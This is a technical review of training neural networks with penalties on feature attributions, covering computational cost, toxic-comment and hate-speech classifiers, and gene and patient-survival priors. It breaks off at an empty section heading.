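Integrated gradients take much more computation because they require a gradient at many points between the baseline and the input. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a classifier of toxic comments in 1 minute with the ordinary loss. Adding a penalty on integrated gradients increased the time to 30 minutes with 50 points per path, or 6 minutes with 10. The penalized models also needed more passes over the data to reach their best performance.

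These times reflect a shortcut. Liu and Avci treated the interpolated word vectors as constants when differentiating the penalty, partly because second derivatives with respect to the vectors were slow to compute. The penalty therefore updated the rest of the classifier directly, while only the prediction loss updated the word vectors.

Expected gradients can save more computation, because the code can estimate an average over baselines and path positions by sampling. In the version that needs the least computation, Erion and colleagues draw one baseline and one random position for each training example and compute a single gradient there. They shift the batch by one place so that each example's neighbour serves as its baseline, which avoids loading more data.

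One sample gives a poor estimate of an attribution. When Erion and colleagues measured attributions on synthetic data, the scores took 100 to 200 samples to settle. Training can use much rougher estimates because each step changes the weights only slightly, and random errors tend to cancel over many steps, as do the errors from estimating the prediction loss on a small batch. One pass over a large dataset draws tens of thousands of baselines.

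The errors don't cancel completely if the penalty squares the attribution. Let $\phi$ be the true attribution, $\hat\phi$ its estimate from $k$ independent samples, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single sample. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\phi^2\big] = \phi^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

and training minimizes the left-hand side, which includes the variance. In the linear horse classifier, the source tag adds 3 to the output and appears on a fifth of the training photographs. For a photograph with the tag, one sample gives 3 if the baseline has no tag and 0 if it has one. The mean is 2.4, with a square of 5.76, but the mean of the squared samples is 7.2. For a photograph without the tag, the corresponding figures are 0.36 and 1.8. The penalty is too large by 1.44 in both cases, and ten samples would reduce the excess to 0.144.

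This bias may even help if the intended attribution is zero. Positive and negative gradients can cancel, making the true attribution zero even though the output depends on the feature. The mean squared sample is zero only if the gradient is zero almost everywhere on the sampled paths where the feature changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines its penalty as a mean of squares for all its attributions. One of these replaces a feature's value with the value from another example and records the change in the output. Averaging those changes before squaring would let increases and decreases cancel.

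With other priors the bias is less useful. A smoothness penalty on $|\phi_{i+1} - \phi_i|$ stays above zero even when the two true attributions are equal, because sampling noise makes the estimates differ. More samples reduce the bias. Erion and colleagues used one sample per example in their main image experiments, 10 for gene expression and 100 for patient records. For squared penalties, multiplying two independent estimates would remove the bias but require a second sample.

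### Networks with exact one-pass attributions

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, avoid sampling by changing the network. They remove every bias and use only activations and pooling operations that scale with their input, such as ReLU and max pooling. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and in general $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for any $\alpha \geq 0$. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to $x$, apart from zero itself. The average gradient is therefore just the gradient at $x$, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline become

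$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a ReLU network without biases, the input times the gradient equals the integrated gradient from a zero baseline, so one forward and one backward pass give its exact value. A bias breaks this equality. For $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(3x - 3)$ at $x = 2$, the input times the gradient is $2 \times 6 = 12$, but the integrated gradient is 6 because the unit is inactive for the first half of the path from 0 to 2.

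Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Hesse and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right category was among the network's top five.

| Network | Accuracy with biases (%) | Accuracy without biases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 |
| VGG-16 | 90.44 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56 | 91.12 |

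Hesse and colleagues also repeated Erion and colleagues' experiment on patient survival, with 100 training patients at a time. The one-pass attributions led to better predictions than expected gradients with one baseline, and expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match them. Using a single baseline is a harder test here than on images because, in the original experiment, all 100 patients fitted in one batch and training lasted only 100 steps, so the errors had few steps to average out. When Hesse and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, expected gradients with 32 baselines took about 130 times as long as their method.

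With more than 32 baselines, expected gradients gave slightly better predictions. Hesse and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing biases and the fixed baseline. With an all-zero baseline, a penalty on the source tag would have no effect on photographs without the tag. The scaling condition also excludes many architectures, including those that use GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers.

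### Transformers and cheaper penalties

Fel and colleagues applied attribution penalties to language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They penalized the attribution to a direction in one internal layer's activations, chosen to represent an unwanted concept such as agreement with the user. This attribution depends only on the layers above that layer. It is a single number for each example, whereas an image mask may cover thousands of pixels.

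A single direction also allows forward-mode differentiation, which takes less computation and calculates the derivative during the forward pass. For the ReLU unit, it starts with 1 at the input and multiplies by 3, 1 and 2 to reach the same gradient of 6. One ordinary backward pass then gives the gradients for the weights, so the second backward pass is unnecessary. Penalizing the squared gradient of every pixel this way would take a separate forward calculation for each pixel.

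Computing a concept's attribution by swapping its value with that of another example requires no derivative, only another pass through the upper layers. Fel and colleagues compared a penalty on this attribution with penalties on gradient-based ones, using a vision transformer trained on bird photographs in which the background always matched the label. With the penalty at an intermediate layer, swapping gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 93.8 per cent, and the product of gradient and activation gave the lowest, 85.9 per cent.

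*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) avoids the backward pass to the input by penalizing each layer separately. For each unit, the forward pass computes the squared slope of the activation times the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights, which is $1 \times 9$ for the example unit. Across 960 training runs on small networks, with several regularizers and activations, mean accuracy was 76.70 per cent with this penalty, 76.36 per cent with a penalty on the input gradient of the loss, and 76.27 per cent with no regularizer. But the layer penalty limits sensitivity in general and gives no score for individual features, so a designer can't use it to specify which features the network should ignore.

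## Toxic comment classifiers: penalizing identity terms

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a comment is rude or abusive, so that a website can review or remove it. Liu and Avci trained one on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the high score to the word "gay". Identity terms such as "gay" correlate with the toxic label in the training comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

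Unlike the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, this shortcut was not added to the data deliberately. It is also harder to separate from the evidence the classifier should use, because a hateful comment about a group usually names the group.

### A target of zero

A comment enters the network as a sequence of word vectors, and the attribution $a_i$ of a word is the sum of the integrated gradients over the numbers in its vector. Liu and Avci listed the identity terms and trained with the loss

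$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} (a_i - t)^2$$

where $I$ contains the positions of the listed terms in the comment and the target $t$ is 0. Other words incur no penalty. The attributions are those for the toxic class.

Liu and Avci treated the interpolated word vectors as constants to save time and to preserve the axioms that integrated gradients satisfy. The second reason is puzzling, because the axioms concern the values of the scores, and this choice only affects which parameters the penalty updates. The penalty still changed the word vectors indirectly. Without the penalty, the ten nearest neighbours of "gay" were all insults and swear words, but with it the nearest was the meaningless token that pads short comments to a fixed length.

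The training set had 95,692 comments, of which 9.7 per cent were toxic. The model was a small convolutional network that read sequences of two, three and four words. Liu and Avci chose $\lambda = 10^6$ because it gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on held-out comments. At that weight, an attribution of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss. The selection favoured a strong penalty here, although selecting by performance on data with the same shortcut can favour a weak one.

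They compared the penalty with two alternatives. One weighted comments with identity terms ten times as heavily in the ordinary loss, and the other replaced every identity term with the same token. They also took a classifier that had already finished training and trained it with the penalty for two more passes over the data.

### Results on template sentences

The Wikipedia test comments contain the same correlation as the training comments, so Liu and Avci measured bias mainly on artificial sentences. Each sentence fills a template such as "Being ___ is wonderful" or "I hate ___" with an identity term, and its label depends only on the template.

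One measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Another is the false-positive gap,

$$\sum_z \left|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_z\right|$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic and $\mathrm{FPR}_z$ is the same share for sentences with the term $z$. The false-negative gap does the same for toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Both are sums over terms, so they can exceed 1.

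| Training | F1, all test comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | .728 | .692 | .885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on identity terms | .739 | .704 | .850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One token for all identity terms | .607 | .528 | .930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | .752 | .697 | .952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
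| Penalty added after training | .720 | .660 | .925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

With the penalty, the probabilities for "I am gay" and "I am straight" were 0.141 and 0.144. The mean attribution of "gay" on the Wikipedia test comments fell from .272 to .000, but the template results are better evidence because they test the shortcut directly, by changing only the identity term in a sentence. On these sentences, the classifier's decisions now hardly depended on which listed term was used.

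The gaps alone can't show this, since a classifier that labeled every sentence harmless would also have gaps of zero, but the rise in AUC rules that out. Replacing the terms with one token makes the gaps zero automatically, because the classifier then receives identical sentences. Those zero gaps also imply that the templates contained only terms on the list, so these results provide no evidence about other terms.

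The comparison on real comments may overstate the penalty's advantage over replacement. Replacement lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on comments with identity terms and by 1.6 points on all test comments. If it had lowered accuracy only on the comments it altered, about three-quarters of all comments would have to contain an identity term. The classifier trained with replacement was probably also worse on comments without identity terms, which suggests that something else went wrong in its training.

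### A target of one

In a separate experiment, Liu and Avci set the target attribution to 1 for a list of toxic words and trained on small samples of the data. With 5 per cent of the training comments, the mean attribution of "moron" rose from .002 to .462. Accuracy improved by a wide margin with 1 or 5 per cent of the data, but the advantage shrank with more data, as the ordinary classifier learned the toxic words without the prior.

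The word list provides much of this information without any attribution. A rule that flagged every comment containing a listed word did better than either classifier on the smallest samples, but both classifiers outperformed it on larger ones.

A target of 1 is also impossible to meet in many comments. A comment's attributions add up to the difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1, so if two toxic words each reach the target, the attributions of the other words must add up to −1 or less. The penalty pushes the toxic words' attributions up without setting realistic values for them.

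### Masking the word in different contexts

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalized a different attribution in BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to detect hate speech. Their attribution measures what happens to the output when the word disappears, so it needs no input gradient and no second backward pass. Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". Plain occlusion masks a word $w$ and records the drop in $s$. Sampling and occlusion first replaces the words around $w$ with alternatives drawn from a language model, then averages the drop over several such contexts $\delta$:

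$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[s(x_\delta) - s(x_\delta \setminus w)\big]$$

The loss adds $\alpha\,\phi(w)^2$ for each group identifier $w$ in the post, where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. Kennedy and colleagues trained with five samples and a context of five words.

A hypothetical example shows why the sampling matters. Suppose a group identifier adds 1 to the score by itself and another 3 when it is next to a dehumanizing word. In a hateful post with both words, masking the identifier lowers the score by 4, so the plain occlusion penalty is $4^2 = 16$. Sampling and occlusion averages the drop over sampled contexts. If one in ten of them contains a dehumanizing word, the average is $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$ and the penalty is $1.3^2 = 1.69$. If training then removes the 1 and keeps the 3, the plain penalty on the hateful post is still 9, but the sampled one is only 0.09. Sampling therefore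 penalizes the identifier's effect in isolation and mostly spares its effect in combination with hateful words, which the classifier needs.

The training posts came from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Kennedy and colleagues chose 25 identifiers for Gab, including "muslim", "black" and "women", from the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier. They used 10 of these for Stormfront.

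To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* texts containing the 25 identifiers and assumed that none was hateful. Accuracy on this set is the share of texts that the classifier does not flag. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 100 per cent, so the news accuracy is informative only alongside performance on the original posts. They tested the Stormfront classifiers on 5,000 texts containing the 10 identifiers. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

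| Training | Gab recall | Gab F1 | News accuracy (Gab) | Stormfront F1 | News accuracy (Stormfront) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Identifiers removed | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

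The most useful comparison on Gab is between removing the identifiers and applying the stronger sampled penalty. The two classifiers flagged about the same share of news texts, but the one with identifiers removed missed more of the hateful posts. The lower F1 score with plain occlusion fits the argument for sampling, but that classifier lost precision, not recall. One would expect recall to fall if the classifier could no longer use the identifiers in context.

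Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and got weaker results. With the sampled penalty at α = 0.1, the Gab classifier's news accuracy rose from 70.5 to 74.6 per cent, but separate runs varied by more than that. For Stormfront, the penalty at α = 1 lowered news accuracy from 91.9 to 90.9 per cent. They did not test the stronger penalty on Gab, so they did not replicate the Gab comparison most favourable to the method.

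### From templates to real posts

Templates make it easy to change one word at a time, but the bias scores they produce depend on the wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier work without changing their meaning. Across four language tasks, the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81 per cent reduction to a 162 per cent increase. Liu and Avci's reduction of the gaps to near zero is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but small differences between methods on one set of templates are weak evidence that one method is less biased.

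Improvement on templates can also exceed improvement on real text. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) applied the plain occlusion penalty to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using half of the Gab posts. The false-positive gap on templates fell by more than three-quarters, from 21.5 to 4.8. On real Gab posts, the difference in false-positive rate between posts with identifiers and posts in general fell by about half, from 35.6 to 18.7 percentage points. The penalty reduced the network's reliance on identifiers in both settings, but testing only on templates would have overestimated its effect on real posts.

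Jin and colleagues also tested whether the effect survived further training. They trained with the penalty on one half of the posts, then replaced the final layer and trained on the other half without the penalty. The template gap was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for the same procedure without any penalty. This suggests that the penalty had changed the network's internal representation of the posts as well as its final layer. On real posts, however, the difference was smaller, at 34.3 against 37.4.

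### Terms outside the list

Every result so far depends on a list of words. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, applied the sampled penalty to a classifier that detects misogynistic tweets and measured AUC on template sentences containing synonyms for "woman". The mean AUC for sentences sharing a term was 71.0 per cent without the penalty and 78.1 per cent with the penalty and Kennedy and colleagues' list. When they deleted "woman" and "women" from the list, it was 68.6 per cent, lower than without the penalty.

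Even with the full list, the penalty lowered F1 for misogynous tweets in the real test set from 70.2 to 60.5 per cent. On another dataset, whose templates contained 50 identity terms, it lowered the mean AUC from 69.4 to 56.2 per cent. Attanasio and colleagues proposed a penalty that needs no list. It penalizes BERT for basing any word's representation on only a few words of the comment, and it raised the mean AUC in both English datasets without lowering F1 for hateful tweets.

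In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had more success with a short list. They penalized only the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", measured gender bias with 222 words for each gender, and found that the short list worked almost as well as the full one. Pronouns are close in meaning to the other gendered words, whereas most of the terms left on Attanasio and colleagues' shortened list, such as "muslim" and "black", have little to do with women. A penalty probably spreads to related words but not to unrelated groups.

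Kennedy and colleagues' word rankings fit this explanation. After training with the penalty, "Muslim", which was on their list, fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by attribution. "Mosques" and "muhammad", which were not on the list, fell only 260 and 635 places. The rankings are based on scores from the guided attribution method, so they are weak evidence about behaviour, but they suggest that a name or a place of worship can keep some of the influence that the listed word has lost.

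Dialect is harder to capture in a word list, because it shows in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied tweets in African American English. In one of the datasets, annotators had labelled 84 per cent of these tweets toxic, compared with 26 per cent of tweets in standard American English. Halevy and colleagues applied Kennedy and colleagues' penalty to reclaimed identity terms and to a pronoun-like construction typical of the dialect, but the classifiers still reproduced the racial bias in the labels.

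Correcting the training labels may work better than changing the training method. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier on tweets by authors whose race was known. The classifier flagged 12.6 per cent of tweets by African American authors and 7.2 per cent of those by white authors. A training method designed to discount dialect, which did not use attributions, left the rate for African American authors at 12.6 per cent. Relabelling 954 training tweets whose standard English versions looked harmless lowered it to 10.6 per cent.

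### When the identity term matters

An attribution target of zero for identity terms is wrong for some comments. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier disregards an identity term even when the writer uses it as an insult. Template sentences do not test for this problem, because their labels never depend on the identity term. A classifier can therefore score perfectly on them if it ignores identity terms or if those terms are removed from the text.

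The penalty restricts the model less than removing the identity term, since the word stays in the input and can change how the network interprets the words around it. The higher recall on Gab is some evidence that BERT used the term this way. But that figure covers all hateful posts, and neither experiment separately measured performance on comments in which the identity term determines the meaning. Wang and colleagues excluded comments with slurs from their data, because a slur can be legitimate evidence of toxicity.

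### Swapping groups in real comments

Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on real comments from news sites by replacing the words for one group with those for another and measuring how much the predicted probability changed. For race, the predictions of an unpenalized BERT classifier changed by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a penalty on integrated gradients reduced this only to about 3.0. The gap in false-negative rates between groups fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, but the gap in false-positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3. Liu and Avci had set out to solve the false-positive problem, and Wang and colleagues had chosen the penalty weight for that result partly to keep the false-positive gap small on validation data.

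Penalizing a different attribution, the input times the gradient, did better, reducing the average change to about 1.5 points. Adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped reduced it to about 0.5 without any attribution, and combining the two methods brought it close to zero. But the swapped copies widened the gaps in both error rates.

These penalized classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues also studied larger language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but only prompted them. Instructing Qwen3-4B not to rely on racial stereotypes reduced the average change from 2.6 to 2.0 points.

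They then checked whether attributions could still reveal bias after a penalty had reduced them. In BERT classifiers penalized for race, occlusion and gradient-magnitude scores still tended to be high on the comments where swapping groups changed the output most. Integrated gradients became less informative after training with a gradient-based penalty, and attention weights became much less informative, especially when the penalty targeted attention. Attributions were also unreliable for choosing the least biased of several models. Swapping the groups in a few hundred validation comments identified that model more often and usually took less computation.

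## Drug response, patient survival and images: priors on the pattern of attributions

A penalty on identity terms needs a list of words and a target attribution for each. Nobody can write such a list for gene expression, the activity levels of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. A biologist may know that two genes work together without knowing how much either should affect a prediction. Erion and colleagues therefore penalized relations between attributions, such as a large difference between the attributions of two related genes, and let training determine the size of each attribution. They tested three such priors, one each on images, leukaemia data and patient survival data. Their controls help separate the benefit of the prior knowledge from that of the attribution method.

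### Three penalties

All three penalties use expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over baselines from the training data. The one for images is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\left|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\right| + \left|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\right|$$

Here $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of image $\ell$.

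The penalty for genes needs a graph, in which $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$. It compares the genes' mean absolute attributions over all $n$ samples, counting each pair once:

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\left|\phi_i^{\ell}\right| \qquad\qquad \Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\left(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j\right)^2 = \bar\phi^{T} L\,\bar\phi$$

The matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian. It has each gene's total link strength on the diagonal and $-W_{ij}$ everywhere else.

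The absolute values matter because signed expected gradients average to zero over the training data. Swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of the integrated gradient, so the scores cancel. In the linear horse classifier, the source tag scored 2.4 on the 20% of photographs that had it and −0.6 on the rest, an average of zero. With absolute values, two linked genes can also satisfy the prior while pushing the prediction in opposite directions.

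The sparsity penalty uses the Gini coefficient $G$, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With $p$ features,

$$\Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j\right|}{p\sum_{i}\bar\phi_i} = -2\,G(\bar\phi)$$

The coefficient is 0 when all features have equal attributions and close to 1 when one feature out of many has all the attribution. The minus sign makes training favour unequal attributions.

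Suppose three features in a row have attributions that add up to 6, and the graph has a single link, of strength 1, between the first and the third.

| Attributions | Total variation | Graph penalty | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 3 | 9 | −0.67 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 6 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 36 | −1.33 |

The pattern 1, 4, 1 has a high total variation but no graph penalty, because the two linked features have equal scores. The sparsity penalty ignores the order of the features. An L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values, is a more familiar way to encourage sparsity, but it would be 6 in every row. It would also be lower for 1, 1, 1 than for 6, 0, 0, although only the second pattern is sparse. Erion and colleagues therefore chose the Gini coefficient.

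A model can lower the total variation penalty by shrinking all its attributions, without making the pattern any smoother. For example, dividing the attributions 4, 1, 1 by ten cuts the penalty from 3 to 0.3. A classifier can shrink its attributions this way by scaling down its scores, which doesn't change the class it predicts. To prevent this, Erion and colleagues divided each image's attributions by their standard deviation before computing the penalty. The penalty in the example is then about 2.1 with or without the division by ten.

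### Smooth attributions and noisy images

For the image experiments, Erion and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained each version five times and added random noise of increasing strength to the test images. They chose the penalty weight that made the attributions smoothest while keeping accuracy on clean test images within 1 per cent of the unpenalized network's on MNIST, or within 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

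The penalty lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.93 to 0.85, but on very noisy images the penalized network was more than twice as accurate as the unpenalized one. A total variation penalty on input gradients, with its weight chosen by the same rule, did not give this robustness to noise.

A weighted sum of three pixels, with the attributions in the table above as weights, shows why smoothness might help. Brightening every pixel by 1 raises the output by 6 for each set of weights. But independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel gives the output a standard deviation of $3.5\sigma$ with weights (2, 2, 2), $4.2\sigma$ with (4, 1, 1) and $6\sigma$ with (6, 0, 0). Spreading the weights evenly reduces the effect of the noise, but it also averages out fine detail, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

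The gain in robustness depended on how much accuracy Erion and colleagues were willing to lose. When they required CIFAR-10 accuracy to stay within 1 per cent, it fell only from 0.930 to 0.925, but robustness improved only slightly, as it did when they penalized input gradients instead. In the preprint, they describe the two penalties as performing similarly on MNIST, but in the 2021 journal version they report that expected gradients gave much more robustness. For the journal version they also tested ordinary integrated gradients, which did worse on CIFAR-10. Most of the difference came from sampling random points on the path instead of fixed ones, and a single baseline was enough for robustness.

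The noise test measures predictions, so it shows that the penalty changed the network's behaviour. The attribution maps are weaker evidence of this. Erion and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on ImageNet with the penalty and found smoother maps with expected gradients, integrated gradients and input gradients. They concluded that the network's use of the pixels had become smoother regardless of the attribution method. But all three methods use gradients, so their agreement adds little support for that conclusion. Top-1 accuracy fell from 70.9 to 69.9 per cent after one pass over the data, and to 67.4 per cent after further training with twice the penalty weight.

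### A gene network and leukaemia drugs

Patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, respond very differently to the same drugs. Erion and colleagues trained networks on 30,816 samples, each pairing one of 218 patients with one of 145 drugs. The networks used the patient's gene expression and the identity of the drug to predict the drug concentration that killed half of the patient's tumour cells. No patient in the test set appeared in the training data.

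The graph came from HumanBase, a database of gene interactions in different tissues, and showed the interactions in blood-forming stem cells. Erion and colleagues first trained a network in the ordinary way, then made five more passes over the data, alternating between the prediction loss and the graph penalty. This left the penalty almost 100 times lower than in the unpenalized network.

They measured performance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in drug response that the model explains, and trained each model ten times on different splits of the patients. The model with the graph prior did best, but the gain was small in absolute terms, since the published chart of $R^2$ values only runs from 0.34 to 0.40.

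| Change to the ordinary network | P value for the difference in $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Graph penalty on expected gradients | 0.002 |
| The same penalty with a randomized graph | 0.23 |
| Penalty on the squares of all attributions | 0.12 |
| Five more passes without a penalty | 0.76 |
| Graph penalty on input gradients | not significant |

The randomized graph had as many links as the real one, but in random positions. Its failure suggests that the benefit came from information about which genes belong together, and the test with squared attributions suggests that shrinking all the scores isn't enough. Neither control rules out a smaller benefit, since each compares a penalized network with the ordinary one over only ten runs that reuse the same patients.

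Randomizing the links also destroys clusters of genes that all interact with one another. Shuffling the gene names while keeping the clusters would test the biology more strictly. The real graph might help for a statistical reason. The measured levels of genes that work together often rise and fall together, so a network that spreads its reliance over a cluster averages out measurement errors, much as it would with neighbouring pixels.

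Erion and colleagues also improved a linear model substantially by using the graph to penalize differences between the weights of linked genes. A linear model's weights are its input gradients, so the graph was useful without a separate attribution method. In the neural network, however, penalizing input gradients did not help significantly, so the choice of attribution method seems to matter more there.

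Erion and colleagues also have direct evidence that expected gradients are more faithful than input gradients, at least for ordinary models on synthetic data. They replaced each method's top-ranked features with their average values and measured the increase in prediction error. The score was 0.897 for expected gradients, 0.872 for integrated gradients, 0.729 for input gradients and 0.400 for a random ranking. These tests did not measure how faithful expected gradients remain after training has penalized them.

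None of the leukaemia results measures reliance on particular genes. The higher $R^2$ shows that the network's predictions for new patients changed and became more accurate. Testing whether the network relies more evenly on linked genes would require changing their expression levels and recording the effect on the prediction.

Erion and colleagues instead examined the genes with the highest attributions. In the penalized network, these genes came disproportionately from 155 known pathways (sets of genes that take part in the same process), including several related to the leukaemia, compared with only two in the ordinary network. But the rankings use expected gradients, the same attribution method that the penalty acts on. The penalty spreads those scores over linked genes, which tend to share pathways, so it would probably produce more pathways even if the network's reliance on the genes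 had changed very little. Erion and colleagues describe the result as expected.

### Ten-year survival from 100 patients

The sparsity prior is a simpler assumption that only a few features matter. Erion and colleagues tested it on an American health survey with about 13,000 patients and 35 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The task was to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later. They trained each network on 100 patients, chose the penalty weight on another 100 and tested on the rest, repeating this 200 times with new random samples.

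Networks with the sparsity prior ranked patients by their chance of survival more accurately than networks with any of the usual alternatives. Each $t$ statistic below is the prior's average advantage in AUC divided by its standard error, so a larger value means a clearer advantage.

| Alternative | $t$ |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 |
| L1 penalty on expected gradients | 11.5 |
| Gini penalty on input gradients | 15.1 |
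| L1 penalty on input gradients | 18.3 |
| No penalty | 22.2 |

The three middle rows show the effects of the penalty's form and the attribution method separately. Replacing the Gini coefficient with an L1 penalty lowered accuracy, and so did replacing expected gradients with input gradients, so the advantage depended on both. The next best method was the L1 penalty on the weights, which uses no attributions.

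The networks with the sparsity prior also had the sparsest attributions, as expected, because the penalty optimizes for this. Erion and colleagues suggest that sparse models could make it cheaper to assess patients, because doctors would need fewer laboratory tests. This would require the models to rely on few measurements, and a small attribution does not guarantee that a measurement has a small effect. One could test this by replacing the low-scoring measurements with average values and checking whether the predictions remain accurate.

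### Learning the prior from facts about genes

The graph prior needs someone to supply the relations between features. In *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019) start from a table of facts about each feature, which they call meta-features, and train a second network to learn how these relate to the feature's importance. For a gene, the meta-features might include how often it mutates in a cancer, or whether it regulates other genes.

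The prediction network $f$ and the second network $g$ train together:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y}\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{x}\big\lVert\Phi(f,x)-G(M)\big\rVert_1$$

The table $M$ has one row of facts per gene, and $G(M)$ is the list of importances that $g$ predicts from those rows. Training alternates between one step for $f$ and one step for $g$. If several frequently mutated genes help predict the label, $g$ learns to associate frequent mutation with importance. It then raises the target importance of other frequently mutated genes, including some whose predictive value is hard to detect in a small dataset.

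The second network can't copy the first, because it must give the same target to any two genes with the same facts. In an experiment on Alzheimer's disease, $g$ took four facts about each of 12,326 genes as input and had a single layer of four hidden units, so it set 12,326 targets with about 25 parameters.

The formula compares each patient's signed attribution with a single target per gene, but signed expected gradients average to zero over the training data. A nonzero target therefore cannot fit every patient, and some of the penalty's effect may be to shrink attributions in general.

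Replacing the facts with random numbers as a control helps separate this effect from the value of the knowledge. Weinberger and colleagues predicted levels of amyloid-β, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, from 1,742 gene expression samples. They also predicted the response of 217 leukaemia patients to the drug dasatinib. The table gives the mean squared error over five splits of the data, with standard errors.

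| Training | Amyloid-β | Dasatinib |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Facts as additional inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Learned prior with random numbers | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Learned prior with real facts | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

With random numbers in place of the facts, the learned prior did about as well as no prior, so the improvement seems to come mostly from the content of the facts. But the standard errors are about as large as the differences between the better methods, and there were only five splits. The comparison with an L1 penalty on the weights is especially close for dasatinib.

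Weinberger and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with two informative features and up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Networks with the learned prior stayed much more accurate as irrelevant features were added, even with only 200 training examples. The prior used each feature's mean and standard deviation. This information was unusually helpful because all the irrelevant features came from the same normal distribution, so the two numbers could distinguish them from the informative ones.

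The second network, $g$, can give a reason for a gene's importance, which an ordinary attribution cannot. Weinberger and colleagues applied expected gradients to $g$. For the leukaemia drug, the property that contributed most to high importance was "expression hubness", which describes how central a gene is in a network of genes with related expression. This agrees with earlier work on cancer. However, this analysis explains the *target* for each gene, which the prediction network may not follow closely.

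### Recent uses on patient records

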